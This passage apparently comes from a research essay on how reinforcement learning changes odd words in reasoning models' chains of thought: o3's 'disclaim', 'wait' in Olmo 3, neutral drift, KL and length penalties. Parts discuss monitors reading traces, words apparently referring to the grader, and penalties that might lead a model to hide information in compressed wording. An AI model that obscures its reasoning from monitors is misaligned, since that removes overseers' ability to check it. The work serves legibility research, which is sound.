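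Another person reran the "glitch" prompt and got a weaker reaction, a single remark about wanting a "more glitchy feel". A puzzle with a glitch theme is a more plausible request than one with a "disclaim" theme, which could explain the difference. With near-synonyms such as "renounce", "sauce" and "visions", o3 briefly mentioned the words but misread them as a request to leave out references. Users see only a summary of o3's trace, so the trace may contain words that the summary omits.

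A more basic objection is that a model could learn to use "disclaim" to mean owning up in its own trace and still treat the word in a prompt as ordinary English or as noise. Schoen made this objection to Nostalgebraist, who had noticed that models seem confused by the odd words when they appear as input. If Schoen is right, a model's confused or indifferent response to the words in a prompt doesn't reveal much about what they do in a trace.

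Word forms are weak evidence against pure padding. "Overshadow" and "overshadows" have no tokens in common, so a habit of producing one wouldn't automatically spread to the other. Both forms occur in OpenAI's traces, which is easier to explain if the model treats them as forms of one word. But some uses of "overshadows" have its normal English sense, so this doesn't show that the strange uses have a meaning.

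A substitution test would be better because it alters the trace itself. Researchers could replace "disclaim" with "admit" or "deny" and see which replacement leaves o3's next steps unchanged.

### A test that controls for repetition

Researchers could test whether meanings changed independently of the loops by comparing three checkpoints taken early in capabilities training, at the end of it, and after safety training.

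The researchers would first score each trace for repetition. One measure is the fraction of n-grams (sequences of *n* words or tokens) that repeat an earlier one:

$$r_n = 1 - \frac{\text{number of distinct } n\text{-grams}}{\text{total number of } n\text{-grams}}$$

If a model writes "disclaim illusions" six times in a row, the 12 words contain 11 adjacent pairs but only two distinct ones, so $r_2$ is 1 − 2/11, or about 0.82. A 12-word sentence in which no pair recurs scores 0. Ordinary prose often repeats pairs, so a real test would use longer sequences, perhaps of eight tokens. It would also compare windows of equal length, because longer texts repeat more.

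Another measure is the compression ratio, the size of the text divided by its size after a standard program compresses it. If 6,000 bytes of ordinary reasoning shrink to 2,000, the ratio is 3. A loop of the same length might shrink to 200 bytes, for a ratio of 30.

Both measures can count copied text as looping. In the survey trace, the model copies out the questions and their options before answering them, so the researchers should remove text taken from the prompt or from files before scoring. A few doublings in a long trace hardly affect either score, so they need a separate count, like the one Kou and colleagues keep for "wait, wait".

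The researchers would then drop the traces that score above a threshold and recompute the share of uses in each sense. The counts below are invented for an example with 1,000 traces per checkpoint, in which "disclaim" has a new sense, "to own up". Uses in looping traces have no identifiable sense.

| Checkpoint | Uses in all traces | New sense | Share | Uses without looping traces | New sense | Share |
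|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early capabilities training | 200 | 20 | 10% | 200 | 20 | 10% |
| Late capabilities training | 1,000 | 360 | 36% | 900 | 360 | 40% |
| After safety training | 6,000 | 400 | 7% | 1,000 | 400 | 40% |

Across all traces, the new sense seems to spread during capabilities training and then nearly vanish. Without the looping traces, its share rises from 10% to 40% during capabilities training and stays there after safety training. Safety training has added 4,900 empty repetitions but has not changed the word's meaning, as Schoen's account predicts. If the share without loops had instead stayed at 10% during capabilities training and risen to 40% during safety training, his account would be wrong for this word.

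Loops can also make a word seem to have gained a new meaning. Suppose a late checkpoint's output contains 1,000 uses of the word, 600 in looping traces and 400 elsewhere. Of those 400, 40 have the new sense. If a labelling model wrongly assigns the new sense to all 600 uses in looping traces, the measured share is 640 out of 1,000, or 64%. Excluding the looping traces lowers it to 10%.

Dropping traces can itself introduce an error if some tasks cause more loops than others. Suppose "disclaim" has 500 uses in the survey environment, 60% of them in the new sense, and 500 in a coding environment, 20% of them in the new sense. The overall share is 40%. If the filter removes 400 of the survey uses and none of the coding ones, and the proportions within each environment stay the same, the overall share falls to 160 out of 600, or about 27%. Matching avoids this by comparing traces that answer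 the same prompt and have similar repetition scores, and by giving each environment the same weight at every checkpoint. The researchers should also try several thresholds to check that the result doesn't depend on one cutoff.

This comparison would show when the new senses and the loops appeared, but it couldn't show that fine-tuning on traces caused the loops. To test that, OpenAI would need to train three copies of one late capabilities checkpoint. The first would learn to reproduce the safety examples in full, the second would learn only their answers, and the third would get the same amount of extra capabilities training. If the loop rate rose from 2% to 20% in the first copy and stayed near 2% in the others, and the result repeated with new random seeds, training on the trace would be the likely cause.

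For now, only OpenAI and researchers with access to its checkpoints can run either experiment on o3. The company's open-weight model gpt-oss-120b does not seem to be a substitute, because Schoen and his colleagues did not find the odd vocabulary in its traces.

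## "Wait" in OLMo-3 and other open models

Unlike o3, several open models have checkpoints anyone can download, and Olmo 3's checkpoints cover every stage of its training. The best-studied word in these models is "wait", which often opens a sentence where the model stops to recheck its work, as in "Wait, is that correct?" *From Emergence to Control* (2025) searched DeepSeek-R1's output for 17 expressions of second thoughts, such as "recheck" and "think again", and found that "wait" accounted for about 97% of the matches.

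*DeepSeek-R1* charts R1-Zero's use of "wait" over training. The word was nearly absent at first, appeared occasionally between steps 4,000 and 7,000, and spiked after step 8,000. *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (2025) reports that the base model behind R1-Zero already wrote "wait" and "Aha" when it answered 500 mathematics questions, so reinforcement learning may not have taught the model to use the word. DeepSeek's keyword counts are also raw totals, so they rise as traces grow longer even if the rate per token stays the same.

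In an October 2026 preprint, Kou and colleagues ask where a model gets the word "wait" and, separately, how reinforcement learning then affects it. The chart does not separate these two questions.

### Where the word comes from

They measured how often 120 released or final models write "wait", mostly on MATH-500, a standard set of 500 competition problems. They treat a model as lacking the word if it writes "wait" less than once per 20,000 tokens.

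Eighteen of the reinforcement learning runs that Kou and colleagues counted started directly from a base model that lacked the word "wait". The nine base models come from the Qwen2.5, Qwen3 and Mistral families and have 0.5 to 32 billion parameters. In 17 of the runs, the final model still lacked the word, although it had become much better at the problems. They report a median accuracy gain of 42.9 percentage points over all 18 runs (the scores in their table give about 41). Open-Reasoner-Zero, which started from Qwen2.5-32B, reached 91.4% accuracy and wrote "wait" four times in about 2.4 million tokens.

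The gains overstate what the models learned, because an unsuitable prompt can lower a base model's score. Before training, Qwen2.5-Math-7B scored 16.9%, 35.8% and 43.0% under the settings of three different runs. But all except one of the final scores are above 70%, so models can learn to solve these problems without the word.

The models could have been rechecking their work using words other than "wait", but in the researchers' own runs from Qwen2.5-Math, "hmm", "hold on" and "let me check" did not replace it. Almost all the openers the researchers found were "however", which usually just marks a contrast. A model could also recheck a step without using any such word, and a word count would miss that.

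The exception is General-Reasoner, a run that started from Qwen3-4B. The base model wrote "wait" once in 434,190 tokens, and the trained model wrote it 0.29 times per 1,000 tokens, mostly in real self-corrections. When Kou and colleagues trained the same base with their own recipe, the rate rose briefly to 0.08 and ended at 0.03. They suspect that the base had learned the word in pretraining, which included synthetic and reasoning-heavy text, but rarely used it until reinforcement learning made it more likely. General-Reasoner's final rate is still less than a tenth of the rate in Olmo 3's base model.

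Fine-tuning on reasoning traces has a much larger effect. DeepSeek fine-tuned Qwen2.5-32B, the base of Open-Reasoner-Zero, on traces from R1, and the resulting model writes "wait" 3.25 times per 1,000 tokens. Of 14 models that did not use the word before developers fine-tuned them on traces, 13 write it at least 0.5 times per 1,000 tokens. The exception, OpenReasoning-Nemotron-7B, uses "but" and "perhaps" more often.

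Olmo 3 acquired "wait" earlier, in mid-training. It used the word about 0.04 times per 1,000 tokens at the end of pretraining, 4.03 times after mid-training and 4.94 times in the finished base model. Reasoning traces, many of them from other companies' models, are a likely source. They make up about 8% of the 100 billion mid-training tokens that Ettinger and colleagues list, and traces by QwQ account for 1.87 billion tokens. Kou and colleagues found that QwQ-32B writes "wait" 4.42 times per 1,000 tokens on their problems. At that rate, the QwQ traces alone would contain about 8 million uses.

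The timing doesn't prove that the traces were the cause, because Olmo 3's accuracy on MATH-500 also rose from 0.1% to 35.7% over the same stage, and a model that can't work through a problem has little occasion to recheck a step. Ettinger and colleagues provide some further evidence from two early versions of the base model. When they applied reinforcement learning to a version with too little reasoning data, its responses didn't grow longer and it didn't learn to backtrack or verify its answers.

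Mid-training seems to have changed the word's meaning as well as its frequency. A panel of annotators read 27 uses of "wait" from pretraining checkpoints and 27 from after mid-training. They judged two of the first group (about 7%) and 15 of the second (about 56%) to be reflective, meaning that the model was reconsidering its own work. The samples are small, so the 95% intervals are wide (roughly 1% to 24% and 35% to 75%), but they don't overlap. The shift happened before reinforcement learning started, so reinforcement learning can't have caused it.

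### What reinforcement learning did to the word in Olmo 3

The main series follows Olmo 3 RL-Zero, which was trained by reinforcement learning on mathematics problems directly from the base model. As a phrase grammaticalizes, people use it more often, settle on a position for it, shorten it and attach it more closely to neighbouring words. Kou and colleagues measure these changes with indices that a program can compute without anyone labelling the text.

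| Index | What it measures | Base model | Final model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frequency | Uses per 1,000 tokens | 4.9 | 12.4 |
| Position | Share of uses that open a sentence | 89.6% | 89.4% |
| Form | Share of uses with the exact form "Wait," | 88.9% | 37.5% |
| Chaining | Uses, per 1,000, that continue a chain such as "wait, wait" | 117.6 | 213.0 |
| Erosion | Average words in a sentence that "wait" opens | 11.8 | 6.1 |
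| Usage | Jensen-Shannon divergence from the base model's uses | 0.002 (noise floor) | 0.05 |

The frequency peaked at 17.0 at step 1,900 and then fell. It averaged 12.68 in the final model over six rounds of sampling, with a standard deviation of 1.55, compared with 5.07 in the base model.

The form changed mainly because the model dropped the comma, as in "Wait no" and "Wait let me", and most of this happened between steps 1,000 and 1,900. Kou and colleagues had predicted that the model would instead settle on "Wait," as a fixed form. They interpret the result as attrition, the wearing down of a form late in grammaticalization. This supports the theory only weakly, because the theory can describe both the fixing of a form and its erosion. They don't claim that reinforcement learning is grammaticalization, and the changes they expected to occur together did so in only one of their series.

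One problem illustrates the shift in usage. Before reading any traces, the researchers decided to use the first problem that the base model, a middle checkpoint and the final model all solved. "Wait" occurs 10 times in the base model's trace and 36 times in the final model's, which is only slightly longer. The base model uses it to introduce doubts about a result, as in "Wait, that can't be right." The final model also uses it to restate values that were already correct, as in "Wait, 2 is 2/1."

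*Oops, Wait* (2026) makes a related distinction in finished models, between uses of "wait" before and after the point in a trace where the probability of the answer jumps. Before the jump, the word usually extends or reconsiders the reasoning, as in "Wait, but actually". After it, the word usually introduces a check or restatement, as in "Wait, but let me double-check". Applying the same split to Olmo 3's checkpoints could show whether the second use accounts for the growth.

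The divergence of 0.05 is well above the noise floor but fairly small. The rise in the reflective sense from 7% to 56% during mid-training would give a divergence of about 0.21 bits. The two numbers aren't strictly comparable, because one comes from hand-labelled senses and the other from automatic clusters.

### Recipes that leave the word alone or remove it

These changes depend on how developers train the model. In Olmo 3 Think, reinforcement learning followed supervised fine-tuning and preference tuning. The rate of "wait" rose only from 3.9 to 4.5, and the usage divergence stayed at the noise floor. The comma became more common again, as the share of "Wait," rose from 55.0% to 78.2%. In the larger Olmo 3.1 Think (32 billion parameters), the rate of "wait" fell slightly, from 4.5 to 4.2.

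The training recipe affects how often a model writes "wait", even when the base model is the same. Kou and colleagues trained the Olmo 3 base for 400 steps with GRPO and no KL penalty, and the word's rate fell to 0.81 times the base rate. At step 400 of the Allen Institute's run, it was 1.58 times the base rate. Kou and colleagues also trained a version with a small KL penalty, which ended at 0.97 times the base rate across all responses and 1.13 times among finished ones. They count this result as undetermined. In the only other released run of this kind in the study, which started from Xiaomi's MiMo-7B base, the rate rose from 4.95 to 6.62.

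In another experiment, the researchers trained Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, which did not use "wait", to write the word by fine-tuning it on 512 correct solutions with "Wait," at the start of sentences. The model then wrote it 7.52 times per 1,000 tokens. After 400 steps of reinforcement learning, the word did not occur in about 3 million tokens, although the researchers had expected it to become more common. Accuracy rose from 41.0% to 77.6% over the same steps.

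The researchers repeated the experiment with a longer response limit to test whether pressure to write shorter responses had caused the drop. Almost half of the fine-tuned model's responses had reached the original limit of 3,072 tokens and earned no reward, so training favoured shorter responses and may have removed "wait" along with other padding. With the limit raised to 8,192 tokens and only finished responses counted, "wait" still fell from 7.45 uses per 1,000 tokens to almost none.

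They conclude that the training penalised the word itself. But in a parallel run, the neutral opener "Next," also fell to about 12% of its earlier rate, so much of the loss may instead come from the model abandoning an artificial way of opening sentences. Deleting "Wait," from the example solutions would have left them intact, so the model had little reason to associate the word with finding a mistake. In Olmo 3's mid-training traces, the word more often accompanied a real check.

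Each released series comes from a single training run, and most of the evidence is from mathematics. On a sample of science and engineering questions, Olmo 3 RL-Zero rarely used "wait", though the rate rose from 0.03 to 0.22 per 1,000 tokens. Each prompt included five worked examples, so either the subject or the prompt could explain the low rate.

### The injected-error test

To measure how strongly "wait" indicates a mistake, Kou and colleagues wrote pairs of unfinished solutions. One solution in each pair had only correct steps, and the other was a copy with one arithmetic error. Each checkpoint continued both, and a program checked whether "wait" appeared within the next two sentences.

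The base model wrote "wait" after 47.1% of the solutions with an error (the hit rate, $H$) and 19.9% of those without one (the false-alarm rate, $F$). For the final RL-Zero model, $H$ was 73.7% and $F$ was 25.4%.

A higher hit rate alone doesn't show that the word has become a better signal, because a model that wrote "wait" after every step would have a hit rate of 100%. Signal detection theory separates how well a signal distinguishes two cases from how readily it occurs:

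$$d' = z(H) - z(F), \qquad c = -\tfrac{1}{2}\left[z(H) + z(F)\right]$$

The function $z$ converts a proportion into a position on the standard normal curve, so that $z(0.5) = 0$ and $z(0.84) \approx 1$. The sensitivity $d'$ is zero if the word is equally likely after errors and after correct steps, and rises as the two rates move apart. The criterion $c$ is positive if the word is rare and negative if it is common.

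For the base model, $z(0.471)$ is −0.073 and $z(0.199)$ is −0.845. This gives

$$d' = -0.073 + 0.845 \approx 0.77, \qquad c = -\tfrac{1}{2}(-0.073 - 0.845) \approx 0.46$$

For the final model, $z(0.737)$ is 0.634 and $z(0.254)$ is −0.662, so

$$d' = 0.634 + 0.662 \approx 1.30, \qquad c = -\tfrac{1}{2}(0.634 - 0.662) \approx 0.01$$

Kou and colleagues report a final $d'$ of 1.29, with a 95% interval from 1.16 to 1.44. The small difference comes from rounding and a standard correction they apply to the rates. The word's presence therefore became a better indicator of whether a step was wrong, though the model also wrote it more often for both errors and correct steps.

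Someone reading a trace usually wants to know how likely a step is to be wrong if "wait" follows it. That depends on how common errors are. Suppose 100 of 1,000 steps are wrong. The base model would write "wait" after about 47 of the wrong steps and 179 of the 900 correct ones, so a step followed by "wait" would have a 47 in 226 chance of being wrong, or about 21%. The final model would write it after about 74 wrong steps and 229 correct ones, which raises the chance to about 24%.

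At both checkpoints, then, most uses of "wait" would follow a correct step. The chance that a step was wrong when the model doesn't write "wait" changes more, falling from about 7% for the base model to about 4% for the final model.

A monitor that estimates the number of errors by counting occurrences of "wait" would need recalibrating for the final model. In the base model, 226 steps followed by "wait" correspond to 100 errors. If the monitor applied the same ratio to the final model's 302 such steps, it would estimate about 134 errors, although there are still only 100.

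### A prediction that failed

Before running the main experiments, the researchers predicted that "wait" would lose its link to errors, a process linguists call bleaching. GRPO reinforces successful responses as a whole, so it also reinforces writing "wait" and then rechecking, as long as the recheck tends to be useful. The reward doesn't depend on whether an error came before the "wait". Over many updates, the model should write "wait" more often after correct steps without getting better at writing it after wrong ones.

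False alarms rose, but hits rose much more. The prediction covered a wider group of words, including "hmm" and "actually". The combined $d'$ for these words rose from 0.57 to 1.09. In Olmo 3 Think it rose only from 0.82 to 1.02, and in the 32-billion-parameter version it fell from 0.97 to 0.86, a change within the margin of error.

The rise in sensitivity doesn't necessarily mean that "wait" changed its meaning. The final RL-Zero model solved 84.9% of the MATH-500 problems, compared with 52.3% for the base model, so it was probably better at noticing wrong arithmetic. A person who learns more mathematics will also say "wait" at better moments without giving the word a new meaning. The test can't separate improved skill from a change in meaning, but that doesn't matter to someone who only wants to know how far to trust the word at a given checkpoint.

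The test also used simple arithmetic mistakes that the researchers inserted into otherwise correct work. A model's own mistakes are often ones it tends to miss, such as a misread question, so "wait" could be a weaker signal of them.

The test also doesn't show whether writing "wait" helps the model correct anything. Kou and colleagues cite one earlier study in which preventing models from writing such words reduced accuracy, but another in which it barely reduced the accuracy of models trained by reinforcement learning. They tried to settle the question by inserting "wait" after correct steps, but the results were inconclusive.

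### A model judge that reversed the trend

The prediction looked more successful when a language model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, judged whether each sentence revised an earlier step, but the researchers did not trust its labels. By its count, revisions fell from 18.0 to 13.8 per 100 sentences during RL-Zero training, while "wait" became more than twice as common. The share of uses of "wait" that led to a revision within two sentences also fell, from 51% to 42%. From these figures alone, a reader could reasonably have concluded that "wait" was becoming a verbal tic.

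The researchers then had a panel of ten people with PhD-level training label 60 sentences from the base model and a late checkpoint, without knowing the judge's answers. They weighted the sentences to represent all the text at each checkpoint. The results were:

| Who labelled the sentences | Revisions, base model | Revisions, late checkpoint |
|---|---|---|
| Human panel | 1.3% | 15.9% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 26.0% | 12.9% |
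| gpt-oss-20b | 1.5% | 12.9% |

The first judge got the direction of the trend wrong because it reported far too many revisions in the base model's text. The second judge, an open model from OpenAI, came close to the human labels at both checkpoints.

The usual check on a judge would not have caught the problem. The judge's agreement with the panel had a Cohen's kappa of 0.64, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, and many researchers would accept that. But overall agreement can hide errors concentrated in one kind of sentence. Suppose 15 of the 60 sentences are ordinary base-model sentences without any word like "wait", and these represent 95% of the base model's text. If the judge wrongly labels four of the 15 as revisions, it is still right about most of the 60, but its estimate of how often the base model revises rises by about 25 percentage points.

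The human figures are imprecise too. The interval for the late checkpoint runs from 4.4% to 36.0%. The panel agreed on each label through discussion, so there is no measure of how often its members would have disagreed. The audit is enough to discredit the falling trend, but not to show how much revisions increased. Kou and colleagues therefore base their main claims on counts and on the injected-error test, which needs no judge because the researchers know where they put the errors.

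### How much of the change is looping

Chains such as "wait, wait" became more common in RL-Zero. A model that repeats the word endlessly is stuck in a loop, so some of the apparent change in the word's meaning could be an early stage of that malfunction.

The published figures give a rough limit on how much chains contribute to the increase. In the base model, 11.8% of uses continue a chain, or about 0.6 of the 4.9 uses per 1,000 tokens. In the final model, the share is 21.3%, or about 2.6 of the 12.4 uses per 1,000 tokens. Without these uses, the rate still rises from about 4.3 to 9.8. Chains therefore account for roughly a quarter of the increase, and most of them may be short doublings rather than loops.

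The growth of chains explains even less of the change in form. The share of uses that continue a chain grew by about 10 percentage points, so it can account for at most 10 of the 51 points by which the "Wait," form declined. Its effect on the usage divergence is harder to separate. If the program had put all chain continuations into one cluster and everything else into another, the rise in chaining alone would have produced a divergence of about 0.012, or a quarter of the 0.05.

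Traces stuck in endless loops could inflate the rate of "wait", but they never finish, so counting only responses that reached an answer excludes them. At step 400, the rate was 1.7 times the base rate among finished responses and 1.58 times among all responses, so unfinished traces weren't causing the rise. Among finished responses to GSM8K, a set of grade-school problems, the rate rose from 4.62 in the base model to 17.10 in the final model. On the much harder AIME 2024 competition, it rose only from 5.03 to 7.37. The increase therefore doesn't simply follow the difficulty of the problem, as it might if the model wrote "wait" mainly when it was stuck.

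These results come from sampling at a temperature of 1.0. At 0.6, the final model wrote "wait" 76.5 times per 1,000 tokens, and 29.1% of its responses hit the length limit, compared with 17.8% for the base model. Loops are the most likely reason for the jump in "wait", since Pipis and colleagues found that every open reasoning model they tested looped at low temperatures and looped less as the temperature rose.

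A rough calculation shows that responses that hit the length limit could account for the whole increase in "wait". Suppose these unfinished responses are 8,192 tokens long and the others average 2,000. The unfinished responses then contain about 63% of all the text. If the finished ones still use "wait" 12.4 times per 1,000 tokens, the unfinished ones must use it about 114 times per 1,000 to bring the average to 76.5. A pure loop of "wait, wait" has a rate of 500, since every second token is "wait". Such loops would therefore have to make up only about a fifth of the text in the unfinished responses.

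To check this, researchers could drop every trace that loops by Pipis and colleagues' criterion and recompute the indices at both temperatures. The same filter would be useful for the experiment that added "Wait," to Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, because about 15% of the model's responses looped after fine-tuning, before reinforcement learning removed the word.

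## Small models trained on arithmetic, and why answer-only reward permits drift

Outcome-based reinforcement learning credits a whole response at once, including words that made no difference to the answer. A word's use can therefore change without any loss of reward.

### Credit for bystander words

GRPO, the algorithm behind R1-Zero and many later reasoning models, maximises an objective that *Rethinking the Role of Entropy in Optimizing Tool-Use Behaviors* (2026) writes out token by token:

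$$\mathbb{E}\left[\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\sum_t \rho_{i,t}\,A_{i,t}\right]-\beta\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi_\theta\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$$

Here $N$ is the number of responses to a question, and $\rho_{i,t}$ compares a token's current probability with its probability when the model wrote the response. The token's advantage, $A_{i,t}$, is how much better or worse than average its response scored. The last term is the KL penalty.

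*EP-GRPO* (2026) points out that all the tokens in a response share one advantage, so wrong tokens in a successful response gain probability and correct tokens in a failed one lose it. Words that have no bearing on the answer also gain or lose probability depending on whether the response succeeds.

A forum post, *A theory regarding the cause of strange words in the CoT*, suggests that odd words become more common because the average reward rises during training, so these words receive more and more credit. This explanation fails for GRPO, which subtracts the group's average reward. If a fraction $s$ of the responses are correct, each correct one has an advantage of $\sqrt{(1-s)/s}$, which falls from about 1.7 when a quarter are correct to 0.33 when 90% are.

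*Vestigial reasoning in RL*, another informal post, argues that training reinforces whatever correlates with reward, whether or not it helps. But training favours a word consistently only if the word affects what comes next. A language model chooses each word based on the text before it, so anything that made both the word and the success more likely, such as an easy problem, is already in that text. If another word in the same place would have led to success equally often, neither word gets more credit on average. A word that has no effect can still be reinforced by luck in a particular sample.

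A pattern that once helped can also remain after it stops helping. The post discusses a model that learned to approve or reject loan applications by a hidden rule, such as approving only Canadians. For the post, Andy Arditi forced the trained model to answer without a trace. It followed the rule 99.5% of the time with a trace, 73.6% without one, and 81.3% when the prompt asked only for a recommendation. The post attributes the remaining gap to the unfamiliar format. But if guessing scores 50%, removing the trace cut the model's advantage over guessing by roughly a third to a half, so the trace may still have helped.

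According to *Restoring Exploration after Post-Training* (2026), GRPO quickly narrows the choice of tokens that decide whether an answer is correct, while tokens that don't affect correctness stay less predictable for longer.

### Neutral drift between two words

Even when the credit a word receives averages to zero, a single training run can still greatly change how the model uses it. Population geneticists call the equivalent process neutral drift, in which a gene variant with no effect on survival becomes common or rare by chance. The calculation below is the author's own and greatly simplifies real training.

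Suppose a model can write either "watchers" or "grader" at some point in a trace and succeeds equally often with both. It writes "watchers" with probability $p$, and $\theta = \ln\frac{p}{1-p}$ is the log-odds of that choice. After a response with advantage $a$, a policy-gradient step with learning rate $\eta$ changes the log-odds by

$$\Delta\theta = \begin{cases} \eta a(1-p) & \text{if the model wrote "watchers"}\\ -\eta a p & \text{if it wrote "grader"} \end{cases}$$

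Because $a$ doesn't depend on the choice, the expected change is

$$\mathbb{E}[\Delta\theta] = \eta\,\mathbb{E}[a]\,\big(p(1-p)-(1-p)p\big) = 0$$

The variance, however, is positive:

$$\mathrm{Var}(\Delta\theta) = \eta^2\,\mathbb{E}[a^2]\,\big(p(1-p)^2+(1-p)p^2\big) = \eta^2\,\mathbb{E}[a^2]\,p(1-p)$$

With $\eta = 0.1$, $a = \pm 1$ and $p = 0.5$, the variance is 0.0025 per step. Over 400 steps it adds up to about 1, so the log-odds typically move by about 1 in either direction, which takes $p$ to roughly 0.27 or 0.73. The true spread is slightly smaller because $p(1-p)$ shrinks as $p$ moves away from 0.5. A second run with a different random seed is as likely to move in the opposite direction as in the same one.

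This changes how likely "watchers" is to refer to the grader. If the traces also use "watchers" for story characters once for every mention of the grader, the grader sense starts at a third of the word's uses. Its share rises to 42% at $p = 0.73$ and falls to 21% at $p = 0.27$.

Real updates average over many responses, which reduces the noise. With 100 responses per update, the same spread would take 40,000 steps. But the same choice may occur many times in one response, and every occurrence shares one advantage. If it occurs 100 times in each response, the two effects cancel and 400 steps are enough again.

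Fabbricatore and Palyulin (2022), in *Gradient dynamics in reinforcement learning*, derived a related result for a learner with two actions, using noisy rewards and a different form of gradient. They split the learner's movement into terms they call selection, mutation and random genetic drift. Selection is proportional to the difference between the actions' average rewards, so it vanishes when the rewards are equal, leaving random movement and a weak pull towards using both actions equally.

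*Drift and selection in LLM text ecosystems* (2026) applies the genetic model to systems that repeatedly learn from their own output. A word with frequency $p$ is missing from a batch of $M$ tokens with probability $(1-p)^M$. For example, a word that occurs once per 1,000 tokens is missing from about 37% of 1,000-token batches. After learning from one of those batches, the simplest such model would never produce the word again. Neural networks don't assign words a probability of exactly zero, so a word is more likely to become rare than to disappear completely.

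In a real network, a change to one word also affects others, so the drift need not be random. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) trained two checkpoints of the open model OLMo 2 on identical responses with identical random rewards. The first had learned mostly from web text, while the second had also seen curated, task-focused data. Training on responses written by the first could raise the second's score from 13.5% to 80.0%, but the first never finished above 9.5%. An uninformative reward can therefore change a model a great deal, and the outcome depends on what the model learned earlier. Words may likewise drift towards uses that were already common in pretraining.

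### What a KL penalty restrains

In the two-word example, the KL penalty adds a pull towards the reference model at each step:

$$-\eta\beta\,p(1-p)\,(\theta-\theta_{\mathrm{ref}})$$

When the penalty's pull balances the noise, the long-run spread in log-odds is about $\sqrt{\eta\,\mathbb{E}[a^2]/(2\beta)}$. A penalty weight of $\beta = 0.05$ gives a spread of 1. With the weight of 0.001 that DeepSeek used for R1-Zero, the spread would be about 7, and the pull would take some 40,000 steps to have much effect. The penalty would therefore hardly restrain a neutral choice over a few thousand steps, even if the reference stayed fixed.

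A stronger penalty discourages unfamiliar words. If the model gives "watchers" a probability of 0.5 where the reference model gives it 0.001, writing the word adds $\ln 500$, about 6.2 nats (the unit of KL divergence with natural logarithms), to the KL estimate. Later uses in the same trace add less, because the reference model is also conditioned on the earlier text and gives words from it a higher probability.

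The penalty can't compare meanings. In a text adventure, the reference model may give "watchers" a high probability, so the word adds little or no penalty even if it refers to the grader. The penalty for losing one sense of a word is also small. If the reference model splits its choices evenly between two uses of a word and the trained model keeps only one, the penalty is $\ln 2$, or about 0.69 nats, per choice.

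Conversely, a model can diverge far from the reference without any change in what its words mean. One group of researchers gave the penalty a negative weight, which rewarded small models for moving away from the reference. The models often kept their reasoning readable and appended long strings of punctuation.

Developers also have a reason to leave out the KL penalty. *Token-Level Policy Optimization* (2025) reports that adding it to GRPO lowered accuracy on mathematics problems, and suggests that staying close to the initial model makes it harder to move towards the few choices that earn reward. The GRPO runs in *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026), a study of reasoning in Greek, don't use the penalty.

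### Stray words that become useful

A word that spreads by chance can later acquire a function, and the reward can then keep it in that role. Suppose a model writes a stray word after some of its steps, and happens to recheck its work 60% of the time after the word and 40% of the time without it. If rechecking a wrong step raises the chance of success by 50 percentage points, writing the word after an error raises it by 10 points. In the two-word calculation, an advantage of that size moves the log-odds by about 1 over 400 training steps. This is no larger than the typical random movement, but it is always in the same direction.

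A stray word can also help without meaning anything. Redwood Research's *Recent LLMs can use filler tokens* describes a test in which Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 had to answer competition mathematics problems with no chain of thought. Adding filler, such as a row of numbers, before the answer raised its score from 45% to 51%, probably because the extra tokens let the model do more internal computation. Repeating the problem had a similar effect. So if a model performs worse without an odd word, that alone doesn't show that the word has a meaning.

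Some odd words may never have become useful. In a comment on *The unintelligibility is ours*, the writer of the post on vestigial reasoning doubts that o3's strings of "disclaim" and "illusions" are more efficient than English, since they repeat a word several times in a row. The writer compares them to language drift, in which wording slowly changes because nothing keeps it fixed.

### Length penalties

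A length penalty is a more direct cause of unusual language, because it makes the reward depend on the trace. *CWM* (2025), Meta's report on an open model for code, describes a reward of 1 for a correct answer and −1 for a wrong one, with a deduction for long correct responses. At the start of training, the deduction applied beyond 8,000 tokens and increased steadily with length, so a correct response scored 0 at 36,000 tokens and −1 at 64,000. Meta phased out the deduction over the first 10,000 steps.

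Cutting 10% of the words from that 36,000-token response would have raised its score by about 0.13. Replacing a word with a synonym one token shorter 100 times would have raised it by only about 0.004. A penalty like this favours a terse style much more than it favours any particular word. The main risk is to legibility, though meanings can also shift if one short word replaces several longer ones.

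An informal forum report describes the opposite pressure, toward longer traces. Someone training a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model to predict betting-market outcomes found that its traces kept getting shorter, so they added a penalty for straying too far from a target length. A target of about 600 tokens produced normal text, about 1,000 produced strange language, and about 1,600 produced gibberish. The text degraded faster at higher sampling temperatures. The model probably padded its traces with filler to reach the target. The person had deleted the logs, so nobody can check the result.

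The researchers who rewarded divergence also imposed strict token budgets on a 7-billion-parameter model distilled from DeepSeek-R1, hoping to produce compressed reasoning that worked but was hard to read. Instead, the model wrote shorter traces that were generally legible. When the budget was very small, it mostly guessed.

In the discussion of *Vestigial reasoning in RL*, a commenter expects a length penalty to remove most useless reasoning. The post's author agrees but advises against the penalty, because a model might learn to hide more information in fewer words. A penalty might therefore reduce neutral drift by removing useless words, but make the remaining words harder to interpret.

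### Three theorems about drift

Sullivan and Koller ask how far a model's language could move from human language under each kind of training. For a prompt $x$, let $P^{\mathrm{HL}}$ be the probabilities with which human language would produce each pair of trace and answer, and $\pi$ the model's probabilities for the same pairs. They define language drift as the average KL divergence between the two:

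$$\mathrm{LD}(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{x}\Big[D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(P^{\mathrm{HL}}(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,\pi(\cdot\mid x)\big)\Big]$$

Nobody can compute $P^{\mathrm{HL}}$, so the proofs treat it as unknown but fixed.

The order of the two distributions matters. A KL penalty puts the trained model first, but this measure puts human language first, so drift is large when a model rarely writes something people might write. If people would write one response 80% of the time and another 20%, a model that writes them 99% and 1% of the time has a drift of about 0.43 nats. A model that never writes the second has infinite drift, even if the first is ordinary.

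Sullivan and Koller prove in Theorem 1 that outcome-based reinforcement learning permits unlimited drift. They count any sequence of checkpoints as a training run if the expected reward never falls. They construct a policy that pairs each prompt's most probable correct answer with the trace least likely in human language, and mix it into the starting model in ever larger proportions. The expected reward never falls, and the probability of every other trace approaches zero, so the drift grows without limit.

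This proves only what the reward permits. The sequence goes straight towards a policy chosen for its strangeness, and the proof gives no reason to think that gradient descent would find it. Infinite drift also does not require a strange trace. A model that gave each prompt the same clear English trace every time would reach it too, because it would never write the other traces that people might produce.

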